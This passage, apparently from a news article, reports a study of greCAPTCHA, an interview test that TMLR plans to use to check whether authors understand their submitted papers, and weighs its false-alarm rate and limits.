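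The interviews will use greCAPTCHA, which Payan and colleagues tested on 31 researchers. Each participant had 15 minutes to answer eight questions about one of their own papers, and another 15 to answer eight about a paper they didn't know. A question might ask about a choice the paper doesn't explain, such as why the authors fixed the order of some experimental conditions. The system's scores distinguished the participants' own papers from the unfamiliar ones with an AUC of 0.90. Participants did not score significantly better on unfamiliar papers from their own field than on those from outside it, which suggests that general expertise isn't enough to do well, though the sample is small.

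Even an AUC of 0.90 would produce many false alarms if most authors are genuine. Suppose the pass mark catches 80% of people who don't understand their paper and wrongly fails 15% of those who do, which is about what such an AUC allows. If 50 authors in every 1,000 don't understand their papers, the test catches 40 of them and fails about 140 genuine authors. TMLR can improve these odds by interviewing only authors it has reason to doubt. Payan and colleagues themselves warn against treating a failed test as proof of a violation. The study also compared people's own papers with ones they had never seen, and someone who submits an AI-written paper could study it beforehand. (Shah, who is an editor-in-chief of TMLR, is also one of greCAPTCHA's developers, so a test by an independent group would be valuable.)

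Payan and colleagues point out that an author who understands the work can still fabricate evidence. For rebuttals, the most revealing interview questions would probably be about the new experiment, such as how long it ran and which settings failed. An author who had first read about the experiment in a model's draft would have to improvise answers that someone who had run it could give easily. But TMLR plans to hold its interviews before the reviews begin, when there are no rebuttals to ask about.
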